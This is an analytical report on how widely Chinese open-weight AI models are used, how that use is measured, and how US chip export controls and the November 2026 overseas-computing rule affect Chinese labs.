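lag = 12 × log₁₀(gap)

A tenfold gap gives a lag of 12 months, and a 3.3-fold gap gives one of about 6. Several different histories could keep the lag at 6 months:

- The poorer lab has a tenth of the physical compute, and distillation always triples its efficiency.
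- The physical gap grows from tenfold to twentyfold, but the gain from distillation rises from threefold to sixfold.
- Distillation contributes nothing, and the poorer lab makes up the factor of three with better methods of its own.

Epoch AI favors the explanation that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the gap in total compute has too, but it has too little data on total compute budgets to be confident. The gap in training compute has grown somewhat, so distillation or better methods may have offset the increase.

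Comparing scores across subjects does not settle the question either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to US ones in coding than in abstract reasoning. This could be because coding skills are easier to distill, or because Chinese labs put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for. scaling01 says followers have an easier job because leaders show them which direction works.

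A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated uses of US models' outputs to offset chip restrictions. A sudden loss of access to US models would better show how much Chinese labs gain from them. If the gain is large, Chinese releases should slow when US labs block distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers an early sign of this. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and an unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

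This is only a rough test because the same source expected new US limits on overseas computing to delay the model further, so a longer delay would be hard to attribute to either cause. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, Z.ai can still make progress by other means.

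### Open and closed contests

Leaders can also work directly on the best existing solution, an advantage that the compute figures leave out. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied how such access affects progress. They collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, in fields from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. In all of them, new records tended to come in bursts separated by long pauses.

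Their model treats each solution as a combination of many components, each with its own score. A person making a new attempt does one of two things:

- With a fixed probability, they start over and draw a new random score for every component.
- Otherwise, they take the best existing solution and try new versions of one component. Once a version beats the old one, the search moves to the next component.

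Small improvements produce most of the records. Each success moves the search to a component that may be easier to improve, which explains the bursts. The number of records after *n* attempts is roughly proportional to n/ln n. Ignoring a constant factor, that gives about 145 records for 1,000 attempts, compared with about 7 if every attempt were an independent random draw.

Nobody can make a small improvement to a solution they cannot see, so the model predicts that disclosure speeds up progress. Yin and Wang tested this on a series of programming contests. Participants could see each other's solutions throughout the early contests, but not during the first two days of the later ones. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases over the same length of time. A record can be a tiny gain, so this does not mean that performance improved 2.3 times as fast.

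When solutions stay hidden, only the current record holder can refine the best one. In the model, the record holder's chance of setting another record after n attempts falls slowly, as 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls as 1/n. Between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt, the record holder's chance halves and everyone else's drops to a hundredth of what it was. The gap widened similarly in data-science contests. Skill may explain some of this, since better participants are more likely to hold the record.

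Yin and Wang apply these ideas to competition between open and closed AI labs without testing them there. Attempts in a programming contest also take few resources, while an AI lab needs compute for every experiment. If the mechanism carries over, Chinese open releases speed up small improvements for everyone, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those three labs can also refine their own unpublished models, which rivals cannot refine. A rival can use distillation to imitate a closed model's answers, but not to replace one component of the model and keep the rest.

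## How widely Chinese open models are used, and how use is measured

If US restrictions have pushed other countries toward Chinese open models, many people in those countries must be using them. Public measures of use give very different results. Chinese models lead in downloads and tokens processed, but US companies collect most of the revenue.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. It counted any request for a model's files as a download, whether it came from a person or a program. Chinese models overtook US ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for US models and 163 million for European ones.

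Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total, about 82%, and much of its lead comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined (32.8 million). Developers often load small models in automated software tests, and every run can add to the download count.

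To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = model's downloads after *t* days / tenth-ranked model's downloads after *t* days

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class, which gave it a score of 4.8. Some of the highest scores belong to US models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days and Nvidia's Nemotron Super scored 11.0 after 60 days, so developers evidently adopt a US open model readily when it suits them. Among Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. Part of Qwen's lead comes from the number of models it offers, with 66 in the Qwen3 family alone.

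### Models built on Qwen

Developers also use Hugging Face to share models they made by further training an existing one. The uploader names the parent model in a tag, which lets Lambert and Brand count these derived models by family. They exclude models with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage the original. Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

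Training a model takes more commitment than downloading one, so these figures are better evidence of which models developers treat as their default. But they count only published models. Cursor's Composer 2 would not count toward Kimi's total, because Cursor has not published it.

Counts of downloads and derived models don't show where users are, which is a serious gap when they are used to measure adoption outside China. Lambert and Brand sort models by the location of the developer's headquarters, so a Qwen download counts as Chinese whether the user is in Hangzhou or Nairobi.

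### Token share on OpenRouter

Developers' requests pass through OpenRouter, so the company can count the tokens each model reads and writes. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an economics paper, explains that developers can also name a fallback model for when their first choice is unavailable.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens without seeing the text. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and averaged 13.0% over the following year, compared with 13.7% for open models from the rest of the world.

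The percentages reported for 2026 are shares of different totals, so they do not form a single series. Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) reports on February's data, and CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) analyzes the weekly rankings up to April. The investor Mark Minevich gives an August figure in a Fortune commentary, *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives volumes for a week in November.

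| Period | Chinese share | Share of which tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% in the lowest week | All | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| 2025 | Nearly 30% in the highest weeks | All | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 72.7% | Ten leading open models | Lambert and Brand |
| February 2026 | 61% | All | Gülen |
| April 2026 | 52% | Nine largest entries in the rankings | CodeSOTA |
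| August 2026 | Over 60% | All | Minevich |
| November 2026 | 85% | Nine leading models | Calculated from Yicai Global |

The November figure depends heavily on which total is used. In the week ending November 22, the six Chinese models in the platform's top nine processed 111 trillion tokens, and the three US models processed 19 trillion. Those six models had 85% of the top nine's tokens but only 53% of the platform's 210 trillion. The share for all Chinese models was higher than 53%, because some of the remaining tokens went to Chinese models outside the top nine.

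OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) allows a better estimate of the Chinese share. Open-weight models handled 73% of tokens on OpenRouter in the week of November 9 and 78% in the week of November 23. Seven Chinese developers accounted for 87% of open-weight tokens in the latest eight weeks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report. Multiplying that 87% by each weekly share puts their open-weight models at 64% to 68% of all tokens on OpenRouter, or about two thirds.

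Closed models' share of the tokens processed by OpenRouter fell from 69% in the first week of December 2025 to 22% in the last full week of November 2026, but their weekly volume grew from about 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion. Total weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion, and open models gained share mostly by taking a larger part of the new use.

Much of this new use came from agents, which send their earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a key that OpenRouter classifies as human. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. Token shares therefore give great weight to a small number of programs that reread long files, and whose owners have a strong reason to choose a cheap model.

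### Who uses OpenRouter

Most use of Claude and ChatGPT does not pass through OpenRouter. As Yicai Global points out, the platform's figures exclude model developers' own APIs, cloud services, models on a company's own machines, consumer apps and websites. The figures therefore leave out people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud.

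OpenRouter's data probably overstate the share of open models among paying API customers. A developer who wants to try five open models, or find the cheapest host for one of them, has a good reason to use an intermediary like OpenRouter, while a company that wants only Claude has little reason to. However, the data also miss companies that run Qwen themselves, and Aubakirova and colleagues note that people are especially likely to run small models on their own hardware.

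OpenRouter also covers only part of the market for hosted open models. It handles 250 trillion tokens a week, or about 36 trillion a day, less than the 40 trillion a day that Cloutier and colleagues reported for Fireworks alone.

The platform is used well beyond the United States and China. In 2025, more than half of the usage in the data came from outside the United States. Aubakirova and colleagues inferred location from billing addresses, which can give the wrong location for people on shared company accounts. English made up 83% of tokens and simplified Chinese 5%. Programmers in China may well write to a model in English, but these figures make it unlikely that Chinese users alone produced the rise of Chinese models.

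### US companies on OpenRouter

Chinese models are about as popular with OpenRouter's US business customers as with its other users. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure that Chinese models accounted for roughly 60% of US companies' tokens in July. It also cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of that month, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Minevich calls 58% in mid-July a record, so the sources must calculate the share differently.

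These US companies could buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google but used Chinese models for 58% of their tokens, so access restrictions can't explain that share. They are the closest thing to a comparison group for users abroad. If US companies accounted for half of all traffic, the Chinese models' overall share of 61% would imply a share of 64% among everyone else. Restrictions could explain some of that six-point difference.

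The comparison has limits. Customers abroad may have worried about losing access to US models well before they lost it, and US companies have less reason to worry about this. The governments and large firms most concerned about depending on Washington may also avoid OpenRouter, which is a US company, and run open models themselves.

### Tokens and money

US companies still receive by far the largest share of spending. Minevich reports that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending. At those shares, a Claude token brought in about seven times as much as the average token from other companies' models. OpenRouter reports that closed models receive nearly three quarters of spending. They had 22% of the tokens in late November, so they earned roughly ten times as much per token as open models.

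The difference is greatest in demanding work. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) breaks down spending by task. Writing software was the largest category, at 16.2% of all spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending in that category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

Outside estimates of spending can go badly wrong, because list prices are often far above what customers pay. OpenRouter's users pay much less for input that a provider has already processed and kept in its cache. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. About 90% of the input comes from the cache, which brings the effective input price down to $1.17. Input makes up 99.2% of the tokens, so the average price is

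0.992 × $1.17 + 0.008 × $40 = $1.48 per million tokens

Vantage nonetheless bases its estimate of Anthropic's billings for this model on $8.27 per million tokens, which is close to the average at list prices, so the estimate is more than five times too high. Minevich does not explain how the analysis behind the "roughly half" figure treated cached input. OpenRouter's own figure for closed models is more reliable because OpenRouter processes the payments.

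Spending also measures mindshare only indirectly, because a cheap model that does the same work as an expensive one will have a lower share of spending, even if every developer prefers it. Still, the gap in spending shows that many customers who could use DeepSeek through the same interface pay several times more for Claude.

### Models in scientific papers

Scientists usually name the models they use, including those they run on their own machines. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for model names. Finding a name doesn't show that the model was used, because "Solar" usually refers to energy rather than the language model, and an article may mention GPT only as background. Dunivin therefore trained one classifier to check that the name referred to the model and another to check that the authors had used it. A third removed statements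 in which authors disclosed using AI to write or edit the article. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

About 40% of these papers used a single model family. These single-family papers are the best guide to what researchers prefer, because a paper that compares many models may include Qwen only for completeness. Among them, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0%, and 61% of those choices were Chinese, so Chinese open models accounted for about 27% of single-family papers. Qwen alone had 22.0%, half of GPT's share, while Meta's Llama had 8.6% and DeepSeek had 3.0%.

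Dunivin then compared papers by the affiliations and names of their first and last authors. The table gives the estimated chance that a single-family paper used a Chinese open model, adjusted for publication date and research field.

| First or last author | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Chinese name, no Chinese institution | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| No observed link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% |

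Researchers at Chinese institutions chose other open models slightly less often than researchers with no link to China (15.0% versus 18.5%), so a preference for openness alone does not explain why they favor Qwen. Language, cost and local support could all contribute, but the study cannot separate these reasons. Among researchers with no link to China, the share of papers using Chinese open models has grown from almost nothing to about one in eleven, which is much less growth than the overall figures suggest.

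Chinese institutions also contributed disproportionately to the increase in the use of all open-weight models. Among papers with usable author data, the share using such models rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Papers from Chinese institutions accounted for 10.2 of those points, although they made up only a quarter of the 2026 sample.

The geographic split is less certain than the totals. Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone, and the rest may have a different mix of countries. Papers also appear months after the research is done, so the 2026 results partly reflect choices made in 2025.

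### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) has the most widely cited estimates by country. It put DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Ground News' *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* also reports shares of 23% to 25% in Syria and Iran. DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

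DeepSeek's highest shares are in places that US services do not fully reach. Microsoft describes China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus as places where US services face restrictions or where access to foreign technology is limited. This supports a simple version of the claim about restrictions, that people who cannot easily get ChatGPT use something else. It is not evidence about chip controls, which do not stop anyone from using a chatbot. Even in Cuba and Russia, DeepSeek had less than half of the market.

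Africa fits the pattern less well. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use there is two to four times as high as in other regions, and Euronews (2026) names Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda among the countries where it did well. Microsoft attributes this to DeepSeek's chatbot being free and to promotion by the Chinese company Huawei and other partners. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that high use often coincided with phones from Chinese companies that had DeepSeek as the default chatbot. Some of those users may never have compared it with other chatbots.

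These estimates are rough. Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage data its software sends back, and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. People who use AI mainly on phones are probably harder to count this way. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa, according to *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*. Microsoft also sells competing AI services and has banned its employees from using DeepSeek.

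A large market share can also represent few people, as in Belarus and Cuba, where overall AI use was low. In a later edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft measures overall use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, which does not show how often they use it or for what.

Finally, the country figures probably reflect use of DeepSeek's own chatbot more than use of its open weights. A person who uses that chatbot depends on DeepSeek's servers, just as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI's. DeepSeek could have attracted these users with a free closed model.

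### Price as a rival explanation

Low prices could produce much of the same adoption even without US access restrictions. In August 2026, according to Minevich, a million input tokens cost $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about 36 times as much. The larger V4 Pro cost roughly a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5.

This price difference adds up over an agent's many turns. OpenRouter reports an average of 112 turns per agent conversation. At 86,200 tokens per turn, a conversation would use about 9.7 million input tokens, which would cost $48 with GPT-5.5 and $1.35 with V4 Flash at those list prices. Caching would lower both bills, but a company that runs thousands of agents would still notice the difference.

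Minevich describes V4 Pro's benchmark performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's, but V4 Pro scored well below GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests. It also cost more to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper US model, on some of the benchmarks. China's price advantage is therefore largest over the most capable US models and much smaller over the cheap ones.

The average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 per million paid tokens in early January to $0.14 by late November. Opus 5.5 cost about $1.48, ten times the average. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, 33% to greater use of cached input, and 16% to a higher proportion of input tokens.

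Aubakirova and colleagues found in 2025 data that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but they expected customers to become more sensitive to price as the models' quality converged. The finding is weak evidence against the price explanation because it compares models of very different quality. Better models tend to cost more, which hides the effect of price on a choice between similar models.

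Events in 2026 fit that expectation. Cheap open models had been available throughout 2025, but OpenRouter reports that only a few labs had models that could do difficult agent work in early 2026, and that open-weight models became good enough later in the year. Their share of tokens then rose quickly. Customers seem to have wanted low prices all along but waited until cheap models could do the work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also reports that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 came out in July.

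Price and restriction are harder to separate in poorer countries. Simons said that Africans could not afford very expensive systems and had to choose between Llama and Chinese models. Llama is American, so on this account cost pushes users toward open models in general, and they then choose between American and Chinese ones on quality. Microsoft also points out that DeepSeek's chatbot is free and does not require the credit card or paid upgrade that Western services may require. Someone without a credit card can be unable to use a US service even where no government or company has restricted it.

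## Chip controls and the growth of China's open models

Some analysts think US chip controls are part of the reason Chinese labs publish good open models that users abroad can turn to. Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar case but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

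Efficiency alone would not explain why the models are open. The full argument has four steps.

1. The controls leave Chinese labs with less compute than they would otherwise have bought.
2. The labs therefore work harder at getting good models out of few chips.
3. They publish the weights so that outside developers will improve the models and build products on them.
4. Publication also lets cloud companies and customers run the models on their own chips, so a model can spread even if its developer cannot serve everyone who wants it.

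### How short of chips DeepSeek was

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the October 2022 export controls. The US banned its sale there a year later. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which first appeared in The Wire China, responds to the argument that the controls backfired. It attributes the H800's availability to a gap in the early rules, because the permitted chips matched the performance of those sold in the US. It also blames smuggling and calls for smarter controls.

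Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US labs had. On that basis, he wrote that the controls "were not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations. If the chip count is right, DeepSeek's early success is weak evidence of how a lab behaves when it is severely short of compute.

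DeepSeek had another reason to care about efficiency. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen traced some of its methods to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. Funds that trade using machine learning often develop unorthodox ways to make their data centers faster.

One part of DeepSeek's engineering seems to come from the controls. The H800 has slower links to other chips than the H100, which helps explain why DeepSeek set aside part of each chip for moving data. Latent attention, by contrast, saves memory on any hardware. Stanford HAI connects the popularity of mixture-of-experts models in China to the shortage of compute, but notes that the French company Mistral had already used the design.

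### Why an efficient lab would publish its model

Serving a model to many users takes chips that a lab also needs for research, which gives the lab a reason to release an efficient model openly instead of keeping it closed and selling cheap access. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's iPhone app overtook ChatGPT within a week of R1's release. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own, and Stanford HAI finds that they rely on other companies' computers to reach customers. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had reportedly integrated their own versions of DeepSeek's models.

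Alibaba does not fit this explanation. It runs China's leading cloud service and could host Qwen itself, yet it publishes the most widely downloaded family of open models.

Some evidence supports the third step, the benefit from outside developers. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared 189 official US and Chinese models with 1,792 models that other developers had derived from such releases. In every size class, the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on benchmarks, and their advantage was largest among small models. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because when hundreds of people modify a model, a few versions will score well by luck or because their makers trained them for the test.

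A popular open model also builds a startup's reputation. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites Moonshot and MiniMax as companies that used their reputations to attract staff, investors and customers. None of those advantages depends on a shortage of chips.

### GitHub activity around four US policy events

Jin and colleagues made the most direct attempt to link US restrictions to China's open models. They combined Chinese policy documents, model releases, research papers and US patents with records from GitHub, a site where developers share code in projects called repositories. A developer who wants to modify a repository usually starts by making a copy, called a fork.

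The researchers counted forks in the weeks around four events:

- August 9, 2022: the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes US chipmaking.
- October 7, 2022: the first broad controls on advanced chips.
- October 17, 2023: an expansion of those controls.
- December 2, 2024: a further revision of the export rules.

The researchers compared each week with the last one before the event. Across the four events, weekly forks per language-model repository rose by 0.143 in the series they associate with China (one extra fork for every seven repositories) and by 0.012 in the US series (one for every 83). The difference was greatest around the events that directly restricted access to chips.

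Activity can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so the researchers used repositories unrelated to language models as a comparison:

effect = (China rise − US rise, language models) − (China rise − US rise, other software)

The first bracket is 0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131, the figure Jin and colleagues emphasize. The second bracket should remove influences that affect all software equally. They plot the full result week by week, but the 0.131 does not include this correction.

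The correction matters most for October 2022. China's National Day holiday ran from October 1 to 7, covering almost all of the baseline week. Chinese developers would have forked more repositories the following week even if the US had not imposed chip controls.

A more serious problem is that the study classifies forks as Chinese or American by the hour of the day, not by the developer's location. Forks made in hours 0 to 17 count as Chinese, and those made in the remaining six hours count as American. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese series also includes forks made during the whole European working day, most of India's waking hours and the morning in New York.

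This split would make a worldwide surge of interest in AI look larger in the Chinese series than in the American one. If forks rose equally at every hour, the Chinese series would rise three times as much, because it covers 18 hours instead of six. Its reported rise is about 12 times the American one, so the extra hours cannot explain all of the difference. Europeans and Indians may account for some of the rest.

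Worldwide surges occurred near these events. The image generator Stable Diffusion became public 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, within the five-week window after the last event. ChatGPT launched nearly eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, too late for that window. The researchers excluded the most extreme 1% of observations, which limits the influence of a single popular project but not of a general rise in enthusiasm.

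The study's margin of error is also probably wider than it looks, because the statistical method treats each repository as separate evidence. The repositories all experienced the same four events, so a coincidence in one month can affect thousands of them at once.

Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association, which is all their design supports. The study would be stronger if it used developers' stated locations and repeated the analysis for dates with no relevant event. Even then, it would show only how users of open models respond to restrictions. It counts forks of Meta's Llama the same as forks of Qwen, and neither count explains why Alibaba published Qwen.

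### Efficiency research, company papers and patents

The same study finds that after the 2022 controls, China's output of papers on efficiency grew relative to that of the US. These papers cover topics such as compressing models, fine-tuning them efficiently and running them on phones. The second step predicts this growth, but the measure is a difference in counts, and China's AI research was growing quickly on every topic.

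Suppose 5% of AI papers in both countries concern efficiency. If China goes from 1,000 papers to 3,000 and the US from 1,000 to 1,500, the difference in efficiency papers grows from zero to 75 even if researchers' interests don't change. The count also includes each author of a paper separately, so larger teams would raise it too. Efficiency's share of each country's papers would be a better test.

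Jin and colleagues searched for model names in the titles and abstracts of papers with authors linked to 35 US and 11 Chinese firms. Companies in both countries wrote about both countries' models, with a modest preference for their own country's. Among researchers in general, Jin and colleagues found broadly similar interest in Chinese models in the US and China. Dunivin counted actual use and found a much larger gap between the two countries. A mention in an abstract may mean only that the researchers tested the model.

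US patents, by contrast, often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance staff discourage companies from disclosing Chinese models, and that the patents therefore understate how much companies use them. Publication delays could also explain much of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so one filed in February 2025, just after R1 came out, would have appeared in August 2026.

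### State support, competition and imitation

Chinese support for open technology is much older than the chip controls. Luong traces it to Red Flag Linux, a government-funded alternative to Microsoft Windows from the early 2000s. The government's 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and in 2020 technology companies and state-affiliated bodies founded the OpenAtom Foundation to coordinate open-source work. Part of the aim was to depend less on US software, and US restrictions reinforced fears about that dependence. Huawei's OpenHarmony operating system, for example, developed as the company lost access to parts of Google's Android.

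State support cannot easily explain the most influential release, which came from DeepSeek. Stanford HAI finds that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct government help, and that Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. The government has mostly helped indirectly, through measures such as training engineers and building computing infrastructure. But open releases still depend on Beijing's permission. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised in July 2026 that China still allowed the open release of a model as capable as Kimi K3.

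Luong reports that the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the US total grew from 213 to 622. China's count grew more than tenfold and the US count less than threefold, but the US added more models, 409 compared with 305. The timing also doesn't show that the chip controls caused China's growth, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after them and gave every Chinese lab a competitor to catch.

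Companies that are behind have good commercial reasons to publish their model weights. They give up less revenue than a leader would, and they can win users who would not pay for a second-best closed model. They give up even less in China, where, according to Luong, customers are less willing to pay for software. Alibaba hopes that users of its free models will buy its cloud services. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen as the base for its flagship model, which could bring Alibaba business from across Southeast Asia.

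Low training costs are a less convincing motive for releasing models openly, because a model that was cheap to train can still be worth selling. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists low costs first in a survey of explanations, citing R1's $294,000, which excludes the cost of its base model, V3.

Competition seems to explain individual companies' decisions to release weights better than chip scarcity does, since a shortage was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for openness. Meta, Mistral and Thinking Machines published weights without facing US limits on their chip purchases. Baidu faced the same controls as other Chinese companies from October 2022, but its chief executive championed closed models, and it didn't open its flagship family until June 2025.

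Baidu's reversal came five months after R1, and imitation probably explains its timing. Many Chinese labs had begun by building on Llama, so they already knew how useful an open model could be to others. R1 then showed that a Chinese lab could become world-famous by releasing one. Moonshot and Z.ai also moved from mixed strategies toward more open ones, and licenses became looser. Alibaba had limited some Qwen2.5 models to research, but in 2025 it released Qwen3 under a standard license that allows commercial use.

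The US put Z.ai on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on January 16, 2025, but it is hard to tell whether this pushed the company toward openness. R1 came out four days later, and Moonshot and Baidu moved toward openness in the same months without being listed.

Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity. The evidence so far suggests that most of these labs would have published weights even without the chip controls, because they would still have been challengers. Chip scarcity may have given the startups that lacked servers a stronger reason to publish.

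### The case that the controls work

Chip controls could encourage open releases and still slow China down. Amodei starts his case for controls by arguing that labs keep spending when training becomes cheaper, because better models are so valuable. In his example, a technique that doubles efficiency lets a lab reach a 40% score on coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He says labs choose the higher score, so an efficient lab with many chips still builds better models than an efficient lab with few.

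He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion. If the controls held, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI. He also wanted to ban the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China.

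Amodei's prediction concerned far more computing power than DeepSeek had in January 2025, so R1 did not refute it. Allen sees some merit in the view that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejects the conclusion that labs no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. By 2026, however, most estimates put the best Chinese models only three to eight months behind the best US models. The controls had not produced the exclusive lead Amodei hoped for, although the lag might have been shorter without them.

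US companies have far more compute than Chinese companies. Epoch AI compared Anthropic with two Chinese labs and found a difference of about ten times. Luong cites estimates that four US technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts China's AI investment that year as high as $98 billion, which would reduce the ratio from about nine to less than four. Some of the compute gap would exist without chip controls because Chinese companies have less money to spend.

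Chinese developers disagree about what holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Baidu's chief executive has said that Chinese companies probably cannot match what Google and OpenAI invest in training. Tang Jie of Z.ai wrote in 2025 that fragmented data was a leading bottleneck. Liang's complaint is the most direct evidence that the controls hurt a leading lab, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its US rivals.

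The controls have also loosened at times. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China under license. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to US customers.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas computing

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computers in other countries. According to BIS (2026), the rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen with a BIS rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

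Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

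989 × 16 = 15,824 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The H800 has the same rating. The 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1 would have stayed under the limit, but the 2,048 it used for V3 would have been almost three times the limit. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked data centers.

Data centers that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

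The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. If halving compute doubled development time, this would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

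The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is similarly bleak. There are early signs that data center operators expect to lose business. Some in Asia have approached US customers to replace Chinese demand, and the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. The price may have fallen for other reasons, and a company that expects to need a license has an interest in stressing the damage.

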